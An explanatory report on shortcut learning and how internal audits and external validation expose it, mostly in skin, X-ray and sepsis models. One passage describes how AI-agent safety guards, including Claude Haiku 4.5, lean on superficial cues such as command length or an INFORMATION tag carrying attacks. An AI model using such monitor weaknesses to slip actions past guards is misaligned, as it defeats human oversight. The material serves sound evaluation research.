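# Internal audits and external validation as ways to catch unreliable AI models

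## Shortcuts and the tests that look for them

A developer trains a machine-learning model by collecting inputs with the right answers and adjusting the model until its outputs match those answers. The developer then measures how often the model is right on examples that weren't used in training, and people compare models mainly by this accuracy. A model can score well on this measure and still fail in use if it relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in the examples.

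A shortcut is a cue of that kind: it goes with the right answer in the training data but is not what the model should judge by. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network that learns to recognize cows from such photographs can rely on the grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the general account. They gathered failures from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software, which researchers had mostly treated as separate oddities, and argued that they were symptoms of one problem. (They use "shortcut" for the rule that a model builds on such a cue. The difference rarely matters.)

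Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink, which then appears in the photograph. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe on three image sets of 130 lesions each (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*). The ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores, and it misclassified more harmless moles as melanoma.

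This can happen even when nothing goes wrong in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the ink records a doctor's judgment, which may rest on information missing from the photograph. The most accurate possible predictor on such data therefore has to use the ink. But in a clinic the model is meant to help form that judgment, before anyone has drawn anything.

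### Why an ordinary test set misses them

Test sets usually come from a random split of the collected examples, with, say, 80% used for training and 20% for testing. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 melanomas, 900 of them with ink, and 1,000 harmless moles, 100 of them with ink. A rule that calls every inked spot a melanoma and every other spot harmless is right 90% of the time. A random split keeps the proportions about the same in both parts, so the rule also scores about 90% on the test set. In a clinic where nobody has marked the skin yet, the same rule calls every mole harmless and misses every melanoma.

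*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors, also points out that the shortcut is equally present in both parts of the 80/20 split. Developers often describe the test part as independent. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call that a misnomer because both parts come from the same source, even when no patient appears in both.

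In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or going by position. All three also work on a test set with the same layout, so a high score there doesn't show which one the network learned. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

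D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same data and the same recipe, changing only details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Their main finding was that the models scored about equally on ordinary test sets but behaved differently on tests built to probe particular weaknesses. So the recipe does not determine whether a model relies on a shortcut, and a retrained model needs its own test even if its predecessor passed.

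Newer and larger models still have the problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six benchmarks of visual understanding without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the public part of a chest X-ray question set with the images removed. On the held-out part, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

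The 70–80% figure somewhat overstates the case because it is a plain ratio, which doesn't correct for the points that blind guessing earns on a multiple-choice test. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for guessing better. It used 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture, and on which random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them. Its answers clearly depend on the pictures, but also on something else, whether cues in the wording or questions that were already in its training data.

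### The decision and its two errors

Based on test results, a regulator, a hospital's purchasing committee or a company's release board can approve a model, refuse it, or approve it with restrictions, such as using it only on photographs without ink. Approving a flawed model harms the people it misjudges, but blocking a sound one also loses whatever good it would have done, and patients may be among those affected by the delay.

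Any procedure for finding flawed models therefore needs two numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of flawed models that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound models that it flags. If an auditor examines 20 flawed and 80 sound models and flags 15 of the flawed and 8 of the sound, the sensitivity is 75% and the false alarm rate 10%. Neither number means much alone, since an auditor who flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the share of sick patients that a model detects. Here the patients are models.)

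Two further measures describe the model rather than the audit. The first, the AUC, is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless moles score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The melanoma scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one melanoma and one mole, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The ink-only rule above has an AUC of 0.90 on its held-out data and 0.5 in the clinic, where every mole gets the same score.

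Log-odds express a probability p as the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. Many risk models add up the effects of their inputs on this scale and convert to a probability only at the end, so it is the natural scale for measuring how much one cue contributed.

### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, with some simple nonlinear steps between them. An invented example small enough to work out by hand takes two inputs from a photograph of a mole: the irregularity of the mole's edge, from 0 to 1, and the share of the picture that is violet. Unit A multiplies the irregularity by 4, and unit B multiplies the violet share by 10. The output is the log-odds of melanoma, calculated as 0.5A + 1.5B − 2.

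For a mole with irregularity 0.5 in a picture that is one-fifth violet ink, A is 2 and B is 2. The output is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Without the ink, B is 0, the output is −1, and the probability is 27%.

The weights are the multipliers 4, 10, 0.5 and 1.5. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every picture. The activations are the values of A and B, which the network computes for each picture. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as something else changes slightly. The gradient for the violet share is 10 × 1.5 = 15, so an increase of 0.01 in the violet share adds 0.15 to the log-odds. The gradient for the irregularity is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the same increase adds only 0.02.

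Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 for the ink and 1 for the edge. These scores form a very simple attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the input changed the output.

Ink adds 3 to the log-odds of every mole in a picture like this one, but its effect on the probability depends on the mole. If the log-odds are 4 with ink, removing the ink lowers the probability from 98% to 73%, a much smaller fall than from 88% to 27%.

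Someone who could read the four weights would find the reliance on ink without looking at any photographs. Real networks are harder to read because they have millions or billions of weights, their nonlinear steps make the gradients change from input to input, and no unit is labeled "violet".

### Four ways to look for a shortcut

Tests differ in the access they require. Query access, or black-box access, is permission to send inputs and see outputs. Internal access, or white-box access, is permission to read the weights, activations and gradients. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous audits need more than query access (*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*), and other researchers have since tested that claim experimentally. A behavioral test is any test that needs only query access. There are three main kinds.

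External validation measures a finished model on data from a place or period that supplied none of its training data. The data must come with the right answers, but the approver doesn't need to suspect a particular fault, which makes external validation the natural first step when there is no such suspicion. It has caught real failures, such as a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. But a drop in the score does not identify its cause. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places anyway, and conclude that nobody can prove a model permanently valid. A steady score can also mislead. If doctors at the second hospital also draw on suspicious moles, the ink-only rule passes there too.

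A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in one cue, such as images of the same mole with and without ink. The auditor compares the model's outputs on the two inputs. This requires a suspected cue, a way to add or remove it, and query access to the model. It often doesn't require correct answers, because an irrelevant cue should not change the output. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the method to agents, which are language models that can call outside tools such as a Python interpreter. The experimenters put a cue associated with programming, such as a notebook cell header, in front of a question, and subtracted the rate of tool calls without the cue from the rate with it. If an agent called the tool on 60% of the questions with the header and 20% without, the difference would be 40 points. When the questions do not need the tool, a positive difference means that the header is causing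 extra calls.

A stress test uses data chosen or built so that a suspected cue no longer goes with the right answer. The rearranged stars and moons are one example. For the skin classifier, it could be a set in which harmless moles carry ink as often as melanomas do. The auditor needs a suspected cue, labeled data with the link broken, and query access to the model. A matched pair measures how far one cue moves an output, while a stress test measures how many right answers the model loses by relying on the cue. Geirhos and colleagues add that the shifted data must still have a well-defined right answer. Pictures of white noise don't qualify, because no answer to them is correct. D'Amour and colleagues also count matched pairs and comparisons between subgroups as stress tests.

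A bad result on shifted data shows that a model fails, but not what in the input the model was using. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) give this limitation as their reason for using attribution maps, which can point to regions of an image.

An internal audit is a search for flaws that uses the model's weights, activations or gradients. One common form is the concept probe, a small classifier that an auditor trains on a model's activations to find out whether a concept, such as ink, can be read from them. The auditor needs access to the model's internals and a set of inputs labeled for each suspected cue, but not the original training data.

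Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a known trap with probes in *ICON decomposition*, using a planted flaw, which is a defect deliberately put into a model to check the auditor's answer. They pasted a microscope-lens artifact into a rising share of the melanoma pictures, from none to 90%, and trained a separate skin classifier on each version. Their own method estimates how much of a layer's variation each cue explains after accounting for the others. The share of the model's output that the method attributed to the artifact rose from about zero to 43%.

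Then they audited the clean classifier, which was trained without the artifact, on images where the artifact correlated with melanoma. An ordinary probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artifact, and the new method less than 1%. The clean model's early layers did encode the artifact, because it was in the images, but the model did not use it. An auditor who assumes that a model uses everything that can be read from its activations will raise false alarms. It is harder to say how well the new method works on flaws that nobody planted, because outside a controlled experiment there are no known correct answers to check it against.

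## Testing a model on data from other sites

An auditor can't tell whether a model relies on a shortcut just from seeing its score fall or hold steady at a new site. Much of the work in external validation therefore goes into designing the test so that the auditor can distinguish a shortcut from other causes, such as patients who are harder to tell apart.

### Running the test

The auditor first freezes the model by fixing the weights, the software version and every step that prepares the inputs, such as cropping an image or filling in a missing lab value. If the developer adjusts anything after seeing results from a new site, that site's data has become part of the training data.

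The next step is to choose sites that differ from the training site in equipment, patients and record-keeping. A test can reveal reliance on a scanner only if the scanner changes. Geographic distance is a poor guide to how much sites differ. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 X-ray classifier on two sets of patients from one institution, with data collected over different but overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

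The auditor also fixes the threshold, the score above which the model raises an alarm, before looking at the new data. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, sells a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version at four US health systems. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. The researchers set a separate threshold at each site to compare sites at an equal catch rate. This suits that comparison but doesn't test a threshold carried over from another site.

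The auditor should also decide what counts as one case before seeing the results, because someone who chooses afterward can report whichever AUC is better. Wong and colleagues got AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted each hospital stay once. When they instead used every score the model produced (one every 15 minutes) and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.86.

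Besides the AUC, the auditor needs the model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match actual outcomes. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk will have the disease. The AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk doesn't change the ranking. The auditor also counts missed cases and false alarms separately by age, sex, scanner and ward, since a model can perform well on average but badly for one group.

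Each of these numbers needs an interval showing how much it could vary by chance, and that interval can be wide even when the dataset is large. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested their detectors on 3,807 chest X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network, but only 39 showed pneumonia. One detector had an AUC of 0.750 at its home hospital and 0.725 in Indiana. The 95% interval for the Indiana figure runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the true change could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.1 to a small gain. The researchers fairly call the two results comparable, but this is not evidence that the detector performed as well in Indiana as at its home hospital.

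### When harder patients lower the AUC

Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups, with risks of 90%, 50% and 10%, and these risks are exactly right at two hospitals, A and B. Each hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them sick. The hospitals differ only in how many patients are in the 50% group.

| Risk given by the model | Patients at A | Sick at A | Patients at B | Sick at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
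| 90% | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 800 | 400 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |

At site A, the sick patient has the higher score in 81% of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and the two tie in 16%. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.88. At site B, the sick patient scores higher in only 32% of pairs, and 65% are ties because most patients of both kinds are in the middle group. The AUC there is 0.64, even though the model uses no shortcut and is as correct about every patient at B as at A.

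Calibration distinguishes a harder mix of patients from a shortcut. At B, half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% are still sick. If the model had relied on a cue that stopped working, far fewer than 90% of the patients at B with a predicted risk of 90% would be sick. Calibration can also get worse for a harmless reason. If a disease is rarer at the new hospital but looks the same there, the predicted risks will be too high overall while the AUC stays the same. So an AUC that falls while calibration holds suggests a harder mix of patients, and a steady AUC with risks that are uniformly too high or too low suggests a different disease rate. When both the AUC and calibration get worse, the cause may be a shortcut or a different way of recording the disease.

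The auditor can also estimate how much of the fall in AUC comes from the patient mix by reweighting the home data. In the example, the auditor counts each of A's middle-group patients four times and each of the others a quarter of a time. A's data then have B's mix, and the model's AUC on them is 0.64. If the model scored 0.55 at B, the mix would explain the fall from 0.88 to 0.64, and only the remaining 0.09 would need another explanation. With real patients, the auditor reweights on recorded traits such as age and severity, so the effects of unrecorded differences stay in the unexplained part.

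The sepsis model's results look like a real example of this. Its AUC was lowest at the University of Michigan (0.82) and Oregon Health & Science University (0.85), large referral centers with complicated patients. It was higher at Emory (0.90) and at MetroHealth in Cleveland (0.92), which include community or safety-net hospitals. At Michigan and Oregon, 39% and 44% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% and 60% at Emory and MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a long stay. Earlier research also describes the second kind as harder to predict.

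Four sites are too few to settle this, and they differed in other ways. Without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in the first hour, and the researchers excluded patients who became septic during that hour. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. Each site had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study tested four local versions on later patients rather than one fixed model at four sites.

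### When the hospital itself is the cue

Zech and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find pneumonia on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital in Maryland, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, and kept the Indiana images for outside testing. There were 158,323 X-rays in all. These are the AUCs on images held out from training:

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
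| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai detector scored 0.085 lower at the NIH than at Mount Sinai (second row). A detector trained at the NIH reached only 0.750 there, so the NIH images are evidently harder to judge, or their labels are noisier. On that reading, about 0.05 of the drop comes from the NIH data and 0.03 from the move. For the NIH detector, the drop understates the effect of the move. It scored only 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, but 0.107 lower than the detector trained at Mount Sinai. A locally trained model is a useful benchmark wherever the auditor can get one, though this comparison is rough because the hospitals supplied different numbers of images.

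The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.733 at one and 0.805 at the other, but 0.931 when the researchers tested it on both hospitals' images together. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH ones. As a result, roughly three-quarters of the pairs of a sick and a healthy patient in the combined test set consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by telling the hospitals apart. When the researchers ignored the images and ranked every patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.861.

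The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side were a strong clue, but removing them wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, each of 36 regions, on average, was enough on its own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

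A pneumonia detector that can recognize the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information, so the researchers varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on test data from those two hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.899 on data from the two hospitals and 0.641 on data from Indiana. The Indiana figures have wide intervals, again because of the 39 cases, but the large gain at the original hospitals did not carry over. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

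The network trained on data from both hospitals still had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so pooling the data may well have made it a better detector. But its AUC of 0.931 on data from those two hospitals greatly overestimated its performance in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815.

Calibration also got worse. Zech and colleagues plotted observed against predicted risk for each combination of hospitals. The slope should be 1, but it ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai detector at the NIH to 10.4 for the NIH detector at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai detector's predicted risks were far too high for NIH patients.

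Building a model for one hospital doesn't avoid these problems. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed these differences only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

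### When sites record the disease differently

Epic's first sepsis model became the best-known case of a commercial medical model performing worse in an outside test than its maker had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Epic had developed and validated the model on a large dataset of 405,000 patient encounters, Healthcare IT News reported.

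At the alarm threshold the researchers examined, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and raised no alarm for 83% of the other patients, according to figures that Patient Safety Solutions cites. In 1,000 hospitalizations, 70 of them with sepsis, that means about 23 correct alarms, 47 missed cases and 158 false alarms.

Part of the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that billing codes are too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or a patient. The two AUCs therefore measure performance on somewhat different tasks, and the difference between them overstates or understates how much performance the model lost at the new site.

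The first model also relied on something close to a shortcut, because it used antibiotics as an input. Wong and colleagues (2026) list this among the likely reasons for its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order carries the doctor's judgment into the model, much as surgical ink does in a photograph of a mole. This input is least useful for the patients an early warning is meant to help, those whom nobody suspects yet. An AUC doesn't show how much of the poor performance came from the definition and how much from the antibiotics. To separate the two, the auditor would have to evaluate the model on the same patients under both definitions, and then again using only the scores from before the first antibiotic order.

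Some later tests of the first model gave better results than the Michigan test, and others gave worse ones. Its external AUCs have ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). A hospital therefore could not have predicted its own AUC from another hospital's.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes how this version trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In the four-site test, which covered 227,091 hospital encounters, its AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites. The old model had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients and was worse at every site. When the researchers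 counted only the scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new model's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90.

The hospitals were already acting on the new model's alarms, which could have affected the results. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study identified sepsis partly by those orders, so an alarm could have caused a stay to be counted as sepsis. A large effect of this kind is unlikely because the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched models. Even when a model has a high AUC, most of its alarms can be false if the disease is rare. At MetroHealth, where the AUC was 0.92, only 20% of the stays that the model flagged involved sepsis.

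Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second model, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues knew of no external test of the second model across several sites before their own, which was published years after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. They note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally.

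### Shortcuts that travel

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained models to detect the disease in X-rays, using images with COVID-19 from one source and images without it from a different source. Every systematic difference between the sources was therefore perfectly correlated with the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors to see what they had learned.

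Their first dataset followed the common practice of taking images with and without COVID-19 from different sources. The COVID-19 images came from a public repository of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the others came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. For the second dataset, they tried to improve on this by taking both kinds of image from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 1,596 X-rays from COVID-19 patients in the regional hospital system and 96,270 X-rays from a single hospital there. They trained networks on each dataset, then tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on the other dataset.

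DeGrave and colleagues found that both networks had an AUC above 0.99 on test data from the dataset they were trained on. When each was tested on the other's dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 for one and 0.70 for the other. Both lost about half of their advantage over chance. The team had expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts, but using it did not prevent the drop.

They then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so the size of the model was not the reason. The two datasets might also have defined a positive case differently, because images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers relabeled the Spanish images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted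 signs of COVID-19.

The researchers made attribution maps to look for the cues the model used. Their method gradually blends a reference X-ray from a patient without COVID-19 into the X-ray under study, adds up the gradient for each pixel along the way, and scales the sum by how much the pixel changed. It then averages the results over many references. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to judge COVID-19.

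As a second way to see what the detectors relied on, they trained a pair of image-generating networks. One learned to make an X-ray without COVID-19 look like one with it, and the other learned the reverse. Training penalized the pair when converting an image and then converting it back did not reproduce the original, which discouraged needless changes. Images altered to show the disease had cloudier lungs, so the training data did contain real signs of it that a model could learn. The generators also added, removed or changed the markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The detectors classified the altered images as the new class, so the generators must have changed most of the features the detectors were using.

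Neither method shows how much any single cue mattered, so the researchers edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between one image with COVID-19 and one without. The log-odds for the image without COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to about even. The log-odds for the other image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but the probability stayed near 99%, so someone who looked only at the verdict would miss this large change. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Four of them changed the first image's score more than the marker did, and none did so for the second. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tend to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the log-odds by about 6.5. Each of these numbers comes from a single X-ray, so they show that such edits can sway the detector but are weaker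 evidence of how often this happens.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that even the performance their detectors kept at the other site may have come partly from cues unrelated to the disease. They trained networks to recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the body from front to back or from back to front, and these networks still worked at the other site. The positioning of the patients also differed between the COVID-19 images and the others in a similar way in both datasets. A detector could therefore use these cues at both sites, and its external test score would look like evidence that it recognized the disease. They conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible but partly a guess, because they showed that the cues were available at both sites but did not measure how much of the 0.70 or 0.76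 depended on them.

Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could pass validation at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and in the NIH data the tube often appears in the X-rays labeled as collapsed lungs. A detector that relies on the tube may do well wherever doctors treat the condition this way, but in an emergency department it would miss patients who have just arrived and don't have a tube yet. Testing at more hospitals of the same kind would not expose this. The auditor needs images taken at the stage of care where the model will be used.

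### Estimating the drop without outside data

Sometimes no outside data exist, or no other hospital will share them. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to estimate a model's AUC on outside data using only data from its home site. They collected 13 datasets covering X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries from 207,487 patients.

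The method destroys the medical content of each record and checks what a network can still learn. For an X-ray, it moves every pixel to a random position, with a new arrangement each time the image comes up in training. There is no longer a heart or a lung in the picture. The only thing left is the count of pixels at each brightness, which depends on the scanner and its settings. The researchers train a fresh network of the same design on these scrambled images with the original labels, and test it on scrambled images that it has not seen. If the data contained no shortcut of this sort, its AUC should be 0.5. Whatever it achieves above 0.5 they treat as an advantage that exists only at home, and subtract it:

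estimated outside AUC = home AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5

MIMIC-CXR is a collection of about 377,000 chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. A network trained on it to recognize five findings, such as an enlarged heart, had an AUC of 0.85 on images from that hospital and 0.63 on scrambled images. The estimated AUC at other sites is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, or 0.73 when calculated from unrounded values. When the researchers tested the network, its AUC was 0.73 on images from Stanford's hospital and 0.76 on the NIH images. One limit of the method is that it gives a single estimate for all other sites, although performance varies between them.

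Across the 11 combinations of home and outside data in the paper, the home AUC differed from the outside AUC by 0.17 on average, and the estimate differed from it by about 0.05. (Ong Ly and colleagues give 20% and 4%, but they average by dataset and let differences in opposite directions cancel.) The estimate wasn't always closer. For a network trained on the Stanford images, the home AUC was 0.79 and the estimate was 0.72, while the outside AUCs were 0.77 and 0.76.

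The method's largest error was on heart tracings. Scrambled tracings gave an AUC of 0.88 and intact ones 0.90, so the method estimated an outside AUC of 0.52, but the actual figure was 0.70. Scrambling changes only the order of the voltages. One of the two diagnoses in that test was an enlarged heart muscle, which tends to produce larger voltages, so the method probably counted a real sign of disease as a shortcut.

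It can also miss shortcuts, because it detects only those that change the overall brightness counts. The researchers acknowledge that it would miss a purely structural one. The position of a patient's shoulders, which influenced DeGrave and colleagues' detector, may be an example, since moving the same pixels elsewhere in the image doesn't change the counts.

Networks trained on scrambled home data and tested on scrambled outside data had an average AUC of 0.52, barely above chance, which supports the assumption that what a network learns from scrambled data is useless elsewhere. There is less support for the subtraction itself, because a network trained on intact images may not gain as much from the scanner's traces as one that has nothing else to learn from. The evidence for the formula is that its estimates were close in most of these tests.

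This method requires training a second model from scratch with the original data and recipe, without needing to read the first model's weights. A developer can do this easily, but a hospital with only query access to a vendor's finished model can't, so it has to collect its own labeled cases.

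## Changing one cue in the input

With counterfactual pairs, an auditor can often test a suspected cue on inputs already at hand, without data from another hospital. A complete test checks whether the cue alone predicts the label, whether the model's output changes when only the cue changes, and whether that change makes the model less accurate. The auditor can do the first check without running the model, so it is an easy way to decide which cues deserve an experiment. But a model may ignore a cue that predicts the label, and only the experiment can show whether it does.

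*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) uses a similar sequence to examine guards, models that check what an AI agent is about to do and block dangerous actions. The three levels of its framework are whether a cue predicts the label, whether the guard's existing decisions correlate with the cue, and whether the guard's decision changes when only the cue does. The paper also measures harm to accuracy, but not as a separate level.

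### Does the cue alone predict the label?

The auditor builds a predictor that is given only the cue and measures how well it performs. One of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's datasets holds records of AI agents typing commands on live software systems, with 176 attacks and 400 honest runs. Ranking the records by average command length, with short commands counting as suspicious, gave an AUC of 0.91. So a guard could score well on these records by using command length alone, regardless of what the commands do.

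Another dataset has 1,220 steps at which an agent is about to use a tool, each labeled safe or unsafe. The researchers built a lookup table that records whether most steps using each tool name were unsafe. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe steps and its accuracy on safe steps, so 0.5 is chance. The table scored 0.93 when the test steps came from the same domains, such as banking, as the steps used to build it. It scored 0.66 on new domains, where only 17% of the steps used a tool name in the table.

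A cue like the contrast of an X-ray is harder to isolate, because disease also shows up as differences in contrast. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, got around this by training a network to detect contrast using only images without disease. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection into two halves, changed the contrast of one half, and trained the network to tell the halves apart, which it could do only by using contrast. They trained another network in the same way for sharpness.

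Each of these "detectives" was then tested twice on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit. The images with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same months, so contrast and sharpness should not differ between the two groups. A detective that could tell the unaltered groups apart would therefore be reacting to the disease or to something else that goes with it. The detectives performed near chance on these images, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 across five network designs. When the researchers then altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, the matching detective separated the groups perfectly.

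Zhang and colleagues ran the certified detectives on four other collections. In COVIDx, a public dataset, sharpness alone separated the COVID-19 images from the rest with an AUC of 0.84, and contrast alone with 0.81. In the other three, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. They also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. On its own test data, the COVIDx classifier had an AUC of 1.00 and the Henry Ford classifier had 0.78. Choosing by these scores would have meant picking the worse classifier, because the COVIDx classifier had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections, while the Henry Ford classifier had 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

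This comparison doesn't prove that contrast and sharpness caused the drop. COVIDx may contain other shortcuts, such as the side markers that DeGrave and colleagues found, and the detectives check for only two cues.

### Does the output change when only the cue changes?

A model's existing decisions can suggest that it uses a cue, but they can't establish it. In the dataset of tool steps, attacks arrive inside a tag that reads INFORMATION. All 352 unsafe steps have the tag somewhere in their history, and so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. But the steps with the tag also differ in what the user asked for and what the agent had done before, so isolating the tag's effect requires editing the tag and keeping everything else the same.

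Suppose an auditor has 1,000 photographs of moles without ink and makes a copy of each with ink drawn beside the mole. The classifier's decision changes for 80 pairs. In 70 it goes from "harmless" to "melanoma", and in 10 it goes the other way.

Some of those 80 changes may have nothing to do with ink. Any change to the pixels can push a borderline case across the threshold. So the auditor also makes a control edit, for example a skin-colored smudge of the same size in the same place, and finds that 20 decisions change. The net effect of the ink is the difference between the two rates:

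80/1,000 − 20/1,000 = 8% − 2% = 6 percentage points

The control rules out the possibility that the classifier reacts to every mark of that size in that place, but the classifier could still be reacting to a flaw in the ink edit, such as a shade of violet that no surgical pen produces.

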